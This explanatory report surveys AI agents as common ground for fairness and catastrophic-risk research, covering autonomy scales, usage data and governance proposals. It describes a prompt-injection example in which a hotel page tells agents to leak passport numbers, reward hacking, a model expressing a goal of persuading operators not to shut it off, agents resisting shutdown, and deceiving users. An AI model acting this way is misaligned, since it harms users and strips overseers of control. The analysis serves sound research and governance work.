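# AI Agents as Common Ground for Research on Present Harms and Catastrophic Risk

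## What is an AI agent, and which two fields of research worry about it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A person might tell one to book a holiday, repair a faulty program or process an insurance claim, and the agent then searches websites, fills in forms, runs code and sends messages to do it. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on its output, but an agent can do harm directly, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products.

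Two fields study such harm. Fairness and accountability research, often called "AI ethics", studies harms that algorithmic systems already cause, such as bias, exclusion and loss of privacy. Catastrophic-risk research, or "AI safety", studies how advanced AI could cause very large or irreversible harm. One of its main concerns is loss of oversight, where people can no longer see, correct or stop what an AI system does. The two fields have a history of ignoring or attacking each other. Some researchers now argue that agents give them a common subject, because a record that lets a bank trace a fraudulent purchase to an agent's operator might also help people keep control of a far more capable system.

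### From model to agent

A language model on its own only continues the text it is given, and it keeps nothing between calls. Other software turns it into an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this software scaffolding, which consists of the prompts, memory, tool access and planning methods that structure calls to the model so that it can pursue a goal.

The core of the scaffolding is a loop. The software sends the model a text that contains the user's goal, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool, in a format the software can read. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again with the longer text. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer, the software reaches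 a time or cost limit, or somebody stops it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study from a software vendor, uses a short definition: a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Within a task, the growing text serves as the agent's memory. Across tasks, the software can save notes to a file, such as the user's preference for aisle seats, and insert them into later prompts. Permissions are rules that determine which tool requests the software carries out immediately, which need a person's approval, and which it refuses. They differ from instructions in the prompt because the software enforces them. The model may not follow an instruction to spend no more than $1,200, but a spending limit in the payment software holds whatever the model outputs, provided the agent has no other way to pay.

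Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery a system needs to count as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Staufer and colleagues are stricter, and include a product in their index only if it can work from a high-level request, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and change things on a computer. Chan and colleagues instead treat agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world towards long-range goals without being told how. An image classifier has very little agency in this sense, much less than a system that plans and books a holiday.

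### One trip, from request to payment

Suppose a user types "Book me a flight and a hotel in Lisbon for the second week of May, for under $1,200" into a travel company's agent. The travel company is the deployer because it operates the agent and offers it to customers. It is also one of the agent's developers because it wrote the scaffolding. The other developer is the AI company that trained the model and rents it out through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The airline, the hotel and the search engine are tool providers, which maintain the outside services that the agent uses.

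The request goes to the travel company's software, which adds its instructions and the customer's saved preferences and passes everything to the model. The model outputs a search request, and the software sends it to several flight sites and adds the results to the model's input. After a few rounds, the model outputs a choice of flight and hotel. A rule requiring permission to spend money then pauses the loop, and the customer sees the itinerary with its price and a button to confirm. Once the customer confirms, the software enters the card details at the airline's checkout and then at the hotel's.

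Each party sees a different part of this. The travel company can see nearly all of it, because the deployer generally has access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs, although Chan and colleagues note that it may choose not to store users' inputs to protect their privacy. The airline sees a search, a passenger's name and a card number, but not the hotel or the budget. The customer's bank sees a merchant and an amount. Unless the travel company passes along the original instruction, neither the airline nor the bank can check that the customer wanted the purchase.

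The AI company receives the whole text at every call, but as separate requests from a business customer. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group these requests into sessions. It also cannot tell whether the financial trades its model orders through the API ever take place, or whether a person reviews them later. It can follow a whole session of Claude Code, its own programming agent, because there it is also the deployer. Whoever operates an agent therefore knows the most about what it did, and the company that made the model may know little about any given booking.

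### Prompt injection and misalignment

The agent may simply blunder and book the wrong week. It may also fail in two ways that have names of their own.

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. A hotel's web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells travel assistants to choose the most expensive suite and send the guest's passport number to an outside address. This can work because the model receives the customer's request and the hotel's page as parts of one text, and nothing in that text reliably shows whose instructions to follow. Chan and colleagues list adversarial attacks and design flaws among the causes of agent malfunction, and add that users who lack expertise in the task may not notice a malfunction.

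Misalignment occurs when a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, and it can arise without an outsider's interference. An agent trained to maximize confirmed bookings, for example, may confirm ones the customer would have rejected. The term also covers much graver cases, in which a capable system works against its users and hides it. A filter on incoming web pages might stop the hotel's trick, but it would do nothing about an agent whose training had gone wrong.

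### Five levels of autonomy

The Lisbon agent stopped for approval before it paid, but its developers could have made it stop more often or never. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases a scale on this choice. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
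|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest steps | Makes the plan and the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and seeks the user's preferences and expertise | Pauses the agent, comments, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
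| 5 | Observer | Makes all decisions and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

At level 1 the traveller does the planning and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3 the agent drafts an itinerary and asks whether a direct flight is worth another $90. At level 4 it presents a finished itinerary for the traveller to approve or reject, and at level 5 the traveller learns of the booking from the log. The model and the tools can be the same at every level. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. Autonomy is also separate from what the agent's tools can affect. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day without supervision, has high autonomy and little power to affect anything.

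Scales like this are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to rate agents that companies build in-house, and traces the levels back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation are a related scale.

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is less clear than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep users from approving actions without scrutiny, and whether a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to get risky actions approved. They also observe that an agent that needs only one click before it can earn money by itself carries much the same risk as one that needs none.

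Users move the boundary as well. Claude Code by default requires approval for every action, but people can switch this off. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among people with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, where a turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. It is at least a sign that people are watching, but it doesn't show whether they catch the errors that matter. A person who no longer approves each step but can still interrupt and redirect the work is neither an approver nor an observer as the scale defines them, so a level describes a product in a particular setting better than it describes the product itself. *Defining AI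 Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That claim is easier to defend if "fully autonomous" means that the user cannot intervene than if it means that nobody does.

### How long agents work unattended

Most unattended runs are short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, while the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic used its own model to estimate that 73% of tool calls in a sample of its API traffic had a human involved in some way.

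Agent use is different inside the AI companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the median OpenAI employee had the agent running for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires running several agents at once. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays in its research organisation for every human workday. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports the company's estimate that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human intervention by October, up from 23% in March. These figures come from OpenAI, which sells the agents.

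Elsewhere, adoption is wide but more cautious. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* describes new always-on personal agents and adoption that is still in its early days. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives survey figures from companies that already deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of them let agents change live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may be partly due to differences in who answered the survey.

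### The two fields

Fairness and accountability research starts from systems already in use, typically facial recognition, hiring software and automated decisions that people have no way to contest. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field's roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Researchers audit systems for bias, write standard descriptions of datasets and models so that outsiders can judge them, involve the affected people in design, and work out which institution should answer for a harm. They tend to attribute harm to the society around the system. For example, software trained on a record of past inequity reproduces that inequity at scale. The field's two main conferences both began in 2018.

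Catastrophic-risk research is concerned with AI systems that may be built in the future. Roytburg and Miller trace it to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, and to the effective altruism movement, which treats preventing this as a moral priority. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into engineering questions, including how to prevent reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task, and how people can supervise work they cannot easily check. Researchers in this field run benchmarks, try to provoke misbehaviour (red-teaming) and examine models' internal workings (interpretability). They tend to attribute harm to badly specified objectives. Much of their work appears as preprints and blog posts.

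Each side has a complaint about the other. Roytburg and Miller call the first the distraction argument, which holds that attention, talent and money spent on speculative disasters are lost to people whom AI harms now, many of them already marginalised. This assumes that both fields compete for the same resources, which is plausible for public attention and lawmakers' time but less so for money, since much of their funding comes from different sources. The opposite complaint, the scoping argument, is that demands for justice or inclusion often lack the technical precision an engineer needs to change a model. A disagreement about evidence underlies both complaints. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite work from the ethics side which holds that fears of losing control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. *Measuring the Machine*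 (2026) adds that money and rivalry contribute to the dispute without fully explaining it.

Some researchers tried to reconcile the two fields. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda from the catastrophic-risk side, held that the AI of its day posed no existential risk, but that problems of fairness and accountability could become matters of human survival once AI had a much larger effect on the world.

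In journals, the two fields mostly ignore each other, and open conflict is rarer than on social media. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,555 papers from the two fields and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's outlook, and ethics papers were over four times as likely to do so as safety papers. Another 59 seriously tried to join the two fields. A language model scored the papers. When the researchers checked 272 of them by hand, their agreement with the model was modest until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the counts for the small categories are uncertain. The overall finding rests on the simpler fact that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

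Roytburg and Miller reached a similar result using a different method. In 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. They left out preprints, where much catastrophic-risk work appears. They also classified 51% of the authors with two or more papers as mixed, so many researchers apparently write about both subjects but keep to their usual co-authors.

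Research on agents shows the same split. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics papers more often examine what happens to people who deal with agents, while safety papers focus on agents that act by themselves or with other agents. In the Lisbon case, ethics researchers would want to know whether the agent steers some customers towards worse fares, and who refunds them. Safety researchers would want to know whether it stops when the customer tells it to, and whether it reports truthfully what it bought. Answering these questions requires a record of what the agent did, and that record, if one exists, belongs to the travel company.

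## Why would the degree of agency connect everyday harms with catastrophic ones?

The Lisbon agent gives one customer a bad fare, and another customer cannot make it stop. In both cases, the agent acted and nobody could see or change what it did in time. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) connects such problems by treating agency as a matter of degree, as does the 2024 paper on visibility, which Alan Chan also led. The 2023 paper was written for one of the main conferences of fairness and accountability research, and its 22 authors included a researcher from Cambridge's Center for the Study of Existential Risk.

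People can catch a system's errors when they write its instructions and think about what could go wrong, when they approve an output before it takes effect, or when they look back at a decision and ask the reason for it. A system with more agency can operate with fewer of these checks, which is much of its appeal. Losing one can cost a traveller some money when the system books flights, but it could do far more harm when the system runs a power grid or sets a country's taxes.

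This matters only if companies build such systems, which in 2023 was partly a forecast. Chan and colleagues saw economic reasons to build them, since a system that needs less human intervention is cheaper to run, and one free to choose its own method may find a better one than people would. Armies may also fear losing ground to rivals whose systems act without waiting for human decisions, researchers win prestige for building such systems, and regulators had put few obstacles in the way. Agency can also emerge without anyone intending it. Language models, which learn by predicting text, became much better at reasoning through several steps when the prompt included "let's think step by step".

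The paper considers whether companies might hold back because AI systems fail so often, and argues that hype and investment would outweigh the failures. The spread of coding agents since then supports this argument. The paper also rejects the idea that any of this is inevitable. A person can campaign to ban one use of AI and still study how to limit the damage if the campaign fails.

### The four characteristics

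Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Each can be linked to both an everyday harm and a loss of oversight. The paper does not make these links itself, but they follow fairly directly from its definitions.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. Someone who writes a literature review with a search engine chooses the queries and the papers, whereas a more agentic system writes the review given only the topic. This can cause everyday harm, because the system may use a method its user would have rejected or been embarrassed to request. It also leads to a loss of oversight, because nobody specified a method against which to check the system's behaviour.

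*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people reported ten private die rolls and were paid one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a program, about 75% asked for honest reports if they had to give it an explicit rule for every outcome, about 50% if they chose example data to train it, and about 15% if they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers attribute this to vague goals, which let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

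In a further study, people wrote instructions in ordinary sentences to human or machine agents, as users of AI agents do, and only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. That is close to the result for explicit rules, so the harm seems to come only partly from handing over the task and to depend also on how vague the instructions are. The agents differed more, with GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly carrying out instructions to cheat fully, while about half of the human agents refused even though they would have earned money by complying.

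Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. If a chatbot recommends the wrong bank transfer, the user has time to notice the error, but an agent that makes the transfer itself leaves no time for that. A human approval step would have caught the error, and people would want the same step in place if a much more capable system tried something dangerous. Approval tends to be less common on harder tasks. In Anthropic's sample of API traffic, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says one reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

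Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. The usual example is a program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which earned a high score by circling endlessly instead of finishing the race. An agent scored on how many customer complaints it closes might similarly close them without solving the problems. The more serious worry is instrumental goals, subgoals that help with almost any objective, such as acquiring money or staying switched on. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Perez and others in which more reinforcement learning (training by reward) made a language model more likely to express such goals, including the goal of persuading its operator not to shut it off. They add that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

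Long-term planning is the degree to which a system's designers build or train it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead. Video and music platforms already use reinforcement learning to recommend content. When such a system optimizes for engagement over months, it has an incentive to change what its users like, because that can be easier than satisfying their existing tastes. Oversight becomes harder because a series of recommendations may follow a plan that no single one reveals, so a person could review them all and find each one harmless.

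Each characteristic adds little agency on its own. A thermostat acts directly on the world and has a clear objective, but its designer specified exactly how it should reach that objective, and it does no planning. A factory robot can work unsupervised for weeks and still affect only the product in front of it, so Chan and colleagues consider it autonomous but not agentic.

### A hiring system with rising agency

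Suppose a logistics company has 40 warehouse jobs to fill and receives 2,000 applications. It first uses a program that scores applicants by a recruiter's rule, which gives two points for each year of warehouse work and five for a forklift licence. This program has almost no agency. The recruiter can read the rule, notice that it penalises people who took years off to raise children, and change it before the company sends any decisions.

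The company then replaces the rule with a model trained on its past hires and asks for applicants who resemble its best staff. Underspecification increases because nobody has told the model what to look for. The recruiter still reads the applications and decides. She can notice an odd score but can no longer see the reason for it, and someone would notice a pattern of low scores for applicants from one district only by comparing hundreds of scores. She can correct any single decision by ignoring the score, at least until she gets used to agreeing with it.

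Next, the company lets the system send the rejections and invitations itself. The model is the same, but its decisions now affect applicants directly. The recruiter meets the people who come to interview and never hears about the other 1,800, each of whom sees only their own rejection letter. An audit of the system's records could still uncover a pattern, and the company could reopen the applications, but by then some of those people will have taken worse jobs.

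Later, instead of a task, the company gives the system a target of keeping the warehouse staffed and first-year resignations below 10%. The agent now chooses where to advertise, whom to message and when to hold interviews. If people with long commutes resign more often, it can meet the target by advertising less in outlying towns. An audit of rejections would miss this because the people affected never applied. A manager could notice the problem only in the advertising records, if the software keeps them and someone thinks to check. The company can add a rule about where to advertise, but the agent may then meet the target another way.

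After several years the agent also sets pay offers, moves money between recruitment channels and learns from its own earlier hires. The company has let its recruiters go, and the agent's software produces the monthly hiring report. Managers may notice a staff shortage but be unable to work out which of thousands of earlier decisions caused it. They can still switch the agent off, but hiring would then stop, because nobody at the company remembers how to do it. They may lose that option if training has also led the agent to avoid being switched off, because it cannot meet its target when it isn't running.

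The company had a sensible reason for every change, and the model's ability to judge an applicant hardly improved after the second change. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They find that the way a deployer sets up an agent, and not only the choice of model, strongly affects whether people can notice a failure, understand it, halt it and reverse its effects.

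### From one company to a whole society

A badly run hiring department is not a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues get from small harms to very large ones through scale and time.

The paper calls a harm systemic if it is embedded throughout society and delayed if its cause takes a while to have an effect. Low-stakes systems can cause both, because decisions that each look trivial can add up to serious damage. The paper's example is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Similarly, if forty employers rent the same hiring model, an applicant whom it misjudges loses forty chances at once, and no employer can see this from its own records. The paper also discusses social media's possible effects on mental health and political polarisation, but acknowledges evidence on both sides.

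The next harm is to collective self-governance, a community's capacity to decide together how to run its affairs. A government might knowingly hand tax policy to an AI system, or separate organisations might each delegate a little more without seeing enough risk to stop. People would then find it hard to take control back, partly because the right objective for such a system is hard to specify and partly because its decisions would be hard to understand. The argument draws on Seth Lazar's publicity requirement, which holds that people's consent makes decisions legitimate only if they know why those in power decide as they do. A system that sets excellent taxes for reasons nobody can follow would fail this requirement.

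Power might also concentrate in a few hands. The paper draws on Burrell and Fourcade, who use the term "coding elite" for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms that much of modern life depends on. Large companies train the largest models, so systems that could run a business or advise on national economic policy would extend those companies' reach into work that software could not previously do.

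In one of these last two outcomes, no human remains in control, while in the other a small group has too much control. Both look much the same to a rejected applicant, who cannot argue with the decision, and this helps explain why the paper could address both research fields at once. The evidence for these outcomes is weaker than for the systemic harms. The rent case had already happened, whereas the loss of collective control is a projection from current incentives and depends on organisations failing to stop a process that many of them could see.

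### Another set of dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also reject a yes-or-no definition and instead rate agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, which is broader than the user's role, the basis for Feng and colleagues' five levels. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued directly to goals that the agent generates for itself, and generality runs from one task to the full range of human cognitive work.

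They scored four systems, all of them now several years old. AlphaGo is DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Waymo operates driverless cars.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can affect only a simulated board. The efficacy scale captures this difference in stakes, which the 2023 list leaves out. Two trading agents with identical instructions and freedom would rate the same on that list even if one managed $500 and the other $5 million. Generality is also new, and it matters for catastrophic risk because a failure in an agent that works in many sectors can spread between them. However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale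 for underspecification, which appears mainly at the top of their goal-complexity scale, where an agent can interpret vague objectives. In the hiring case, greater underspecification is what first stops the recruiter from seeing why an applicant scored badly, so the 2023 list describes that loss better.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions also give more guidance on oversight. An agent with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Goal complexity determines how people can check the work. They can compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but they have no such reference for a five-year hiring strategy, and may need other AI systems or tools that examine the model's internal workings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that, unless developers have contained the system's effects, limited its capabilities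 and robustly aligned it, full autonomy is undesirable because the user or operator loses control.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think the word "agent" excuses the people who make the software, and call AI agency a myth that hides human choices and the often exploitative labour behind AI systems. Chan and colleagues agree about the choices and the labour but draw the opposite conclusion. They see agency and responsibility as separate. For example, an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee who acted independently causes harm. Chan and colleagues also argue that people who rule out machine agency altogether will not recognise when they are giving up their own.

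The reply is logically sound, and it has some support from a survey the paper cites, in which respondents tended to place moral responsibility on developers rather than on fictional AI robots. But the die-roll experiment shows why the critics worry. People asked for far more cheating when they could leave the details to a machine, which suggests that some will welcome the distance an agent puts between them and the act. The employment analogy also assumes that everyone knows who the employer is. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documented ten substantial vulnerabilities in autonomous agents during a two-week experiment, but left open who is responsible for what such agents do. An agent can have a model from one company, software from another and instructions from a third party, so separating agency from responsibility does not settle how to divide the blame.

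Another objection is that fairness researchers already study automated decision-making, in which algorithms make or carry out decisions without human intervention. Chan and colleagues accept that many of the harms are the same and present their work as a continuation. But they claim that agents differ because they receive tasks without low-level instructions and can act in open-ended settings over long periods. The hiring example suggests that both sides are partly right. Existing methods work well for the scoring rule and the system that sends out rejections, because an auditor can compare the people accepted with those rejected. They work poorly for the agent that chooses where to advertise, because the people it harms appear in no dataset. When the paper came out, Chan and colleagues could say this gap existed because such systems were not yet widely used, but that explanation no longer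 holds.

The strongest objection to a simple version of the argument is that systems with little agency also cause severe harm. Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 453 involved low autonomy, meaning that the user took part at each step, and 242 involved high autonomy. All twelve of their types of failure occurred in both groups. Two people died after using chatbots that did nothing except talk to them. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after ten months of attachment to a companion chatbot that, according to a lawsuit, fuelled his obsession. A 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while travelling to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and given him an address.

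A defender can answer that the argument only requires agency to make harm harder to see, stop or reverse, even if harm has other sources. The incidents are consistent with that. Of the 60 cases in which people saw a problem but had no time to prevent its effects, 54 involved high autonomy. The harm also reached people who had never dealt with the agent, including a gym member who lost a place on a waiting list because somebody else's agent was testing the booking system. These counts come from publicly reported incidents, so they don't measure how common each failure is. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so the systems differ in age and ability as well as autonomy.

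Chan and colleagues suggest that societies might agree on a threshold of agency above which a system could not operate in sectors such as finance, health care or the military. Such a threshold would still allow the companion chatbots. Agency may be a good guide to which systems people could lose control of, but judging a system's harms would also require asking who uses it and how it affects them.

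### Has anyone measured agency against harm?

The 2023 paper called for measures of agency so that researchers could study when agency causes or accompanies harm. Much of the later literature asserts this relationship without measuring it. *Defining AI Agents* states that harmful behaviour becomes more likely as autonomy grows, but one of the two works it cites, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is conceptual. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly states that people's practical ability to monitor and correct agents shrinks as they grant agents more autonomy.

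In the largest attempt to chart autonomy against risk, Anthropic used its own model to rate 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 on each. Risk did not simply rise with autonomy. Routine checks of whether a computer system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. Few groups of actions scored high on both, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But the ratings cover potential harm, not harm that occurred, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Anthropic also rated each action separately, so the ratings would miss harm that builds up over a long plan.

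Other studies isolate a single component of agency. The die-roll experiment varied how precisely people had to state their instructions and measured both their dishonesty and the machine's compliance. Across 1,800 agent runs in 16 kinds of ordinary work, *The Missing Boundary* (2026) varies the pressure to reach a goal, the loss of information about limits, and the opportunity to do something unsafe, then checks for unauthorised effects outside the task. These conditions are relevant to goal-directedness and to long tasks, in which software may shorten the agent's memory and drop a rule in the process, but they do not measure agency itself. For autonomy, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a cheaper approach that scores the code around a model without running the agent, so harm would have to be measured separately.

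One way of measuring harm comes from Rabanser and colleagues, whose formula *Defining AI Agents* reproduces:

Risk = (1 − Compliance) × (1 − Harm)

Compliance reflects how well an agent keeps within its limits. The harm score falls as violations become more serious, so one minus that score is their average severity. If a hiring agent breaks a limit in 4% of its runs, and the average severity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its risk is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. Another agent could have the same risk if its violations were half as frequent and twice as severe. This is a reason to report frequency and severity separately when connecting everyday harms with catastrophic ones.

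None of these studies scores a range of systems on all four characteristics and compares the scores with actual harm. Wang and colleagues propose the kind of test that would come closest. It would hold the model and the task fixed, change only how much the agent does between points of human involvement, and record whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. For the logistics company, that would mean giving one model the same 2,000 applications twice, first as an adviser and then with permission to send the letters, and counting the unfair rejections a recruiter caught before they went out.

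## Who proposes to study both kinds of harm together, and how do the proposals differ?

A test like that would show how much oversight people lose when a system acts for them, but not what a company or a government should do about it. Since 2023, several groups have published agendas on agents that cover both everyday and catastrophic harm. Some analyse both with one method, some propose one policy for both, and some do little more than discuss both in one document.

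OpenAI published the earliest of these proposals, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in April 2024 with *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* by Iason Gabriel and colleagues. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the law and economics of delegation to AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) study harm that arises between agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for limiting what companies build. The most recent agenda is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

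| Agenda | The shared problem | Main recommendation | Audience | What the two kinds of harm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nobody may answer for what an agent does | Practices divided among developer, deployer and user | AI companies and their customers | A policy |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | An assistant may serve one party at the expense of others | Balance the interests of user, developer and society | Developers, researchers, policymakers | Mostly a document |
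| Kolt | People delegate to agents they cannot fully supervise | Inclusivity, visibility and liability | Lawmakers and AI companies | A method |
| Hammond and colleagues | Agents can cause harm together that none would cause alone | Study and test groups of agents | Researchers and policymakers | A method |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Risk rises as people give up control | Do not build fully autonomous agents | Developers and policymakers | A method and a policy |
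| Bengio and colleagues | Safety research lags behind deployment | Research priorities for each policy area | Funders, governments, AI companies | A document and some techniques |

### The two company papers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote about agents before they had much to sell. OpenAI released Operator, its first agent, only in January 2025.

Shavit and colleagues set out what the model's developer, the deployer and the user should each do to keep an agent safe. Their proposed practices are to check that the agent suits the task, require approval for consequential actions, monitor the agent automatically, make its actions traceable and keep a way to stop it. The practices rest on the principle, which Kolt quotes, that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. The same practices are meant to address both kinds of harm, so the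 off-switch that helps a traveller whose agent is booking the wrong week is also meant to help people facing a far more capable system.

Shavit and colleagues also described ways such measures could fail. An agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to take it, and a record of an agent's reasoning could grow too long for any user to follow.

Gabriel and colleagues chose a broader subject and connected its parts more loosely. They ask whether an assistant strikes the right balance between its user, its developer and society. An assistant that manipulates its user to benefit its developer fails this test, and so does one that helps its user harm other people. Separate chapters cover safety, manipulation, privacy and unequal access. The idea of balance links these chapters, but each subject has its own methods, so a safety researcher and a fairness researcher could each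 read only their own part.

### Delegation as the common problem

Kolt, a law professor, uses economics and the common law of agency to analyse AI agents. Economists call the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent, and they study the costs that arise when the agent's behaviour departs from the principal's goals. Judge-made common law has its own rules for this relationship. Kolt does not claim that AI agents already count as agents in law. According to the Restatement, an authoritative summary of American agency law, a computer program cannot at present be one.

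His main example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user knows less than the agent. She may not know in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop, and afterwards she can easily see the profit but not the methods behind it. A human agent has a legal duty to tell the principal important facts. Giving an AI agent a similar duty would require someone to establish what the system "knows", which is an open scientific question.

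Her instruction also leaves the agent a lot of discretion, since it does not specify which customers to target or how to market to them. Legally, a human agent is expected to work out what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often. But each question reduces the benefit of delegating.

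The duty of loyalty connects the two kinds of harm most closely. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. An AI agent might use the shop's data to train a new model that the user never asked for, which is an ordinary privacy harm. It might also deceive the user because of how it was trained, which is a central worry of catastrophic-risk research. Kolt discusses both under loyalty and says that translating this duty to AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem itself. He adds that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests was limited, though growing.

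An AI agent may also create subagents to help it. A human agent can appoint a subagent with the principal's consent or in an emergency, but it isn't clear whether an AI subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the user.

The usual remedies work poorly for AI agents. Employers use pay to align an employee's interests with their own, but software doesn't necessarily value money, and Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that a program designed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest with anyone it worked for. Better incentives also would not fix the many failures that come from a lack of competence. Supervision is difficult because people would have to check systems built to outperform them, at speeds they cannot match. AI systems could do the checking, but they may have the same faults. Punishment has little effect on something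 that does not value money or freedom. Dismissal can be costly, as it was for the logistics company that had forgotten how to hire, and it may fail if an agent can resist being shut down.

Kolt recommends three principles instead. Inclusivity means that agents should serve more than their users' interests, since an online shop's agent could be perfectly loyal to its owner and still charge some customers unfair prices. He leaves open whose interests should count and how to weigh them. Visibility means knowing what agents do, and he adopts the identifiers, monitoring and logs that Chan and colleagues proposed for this. Liability means that responsibility for harm should fall on the companies and people best able to prevent it and to pay for it.

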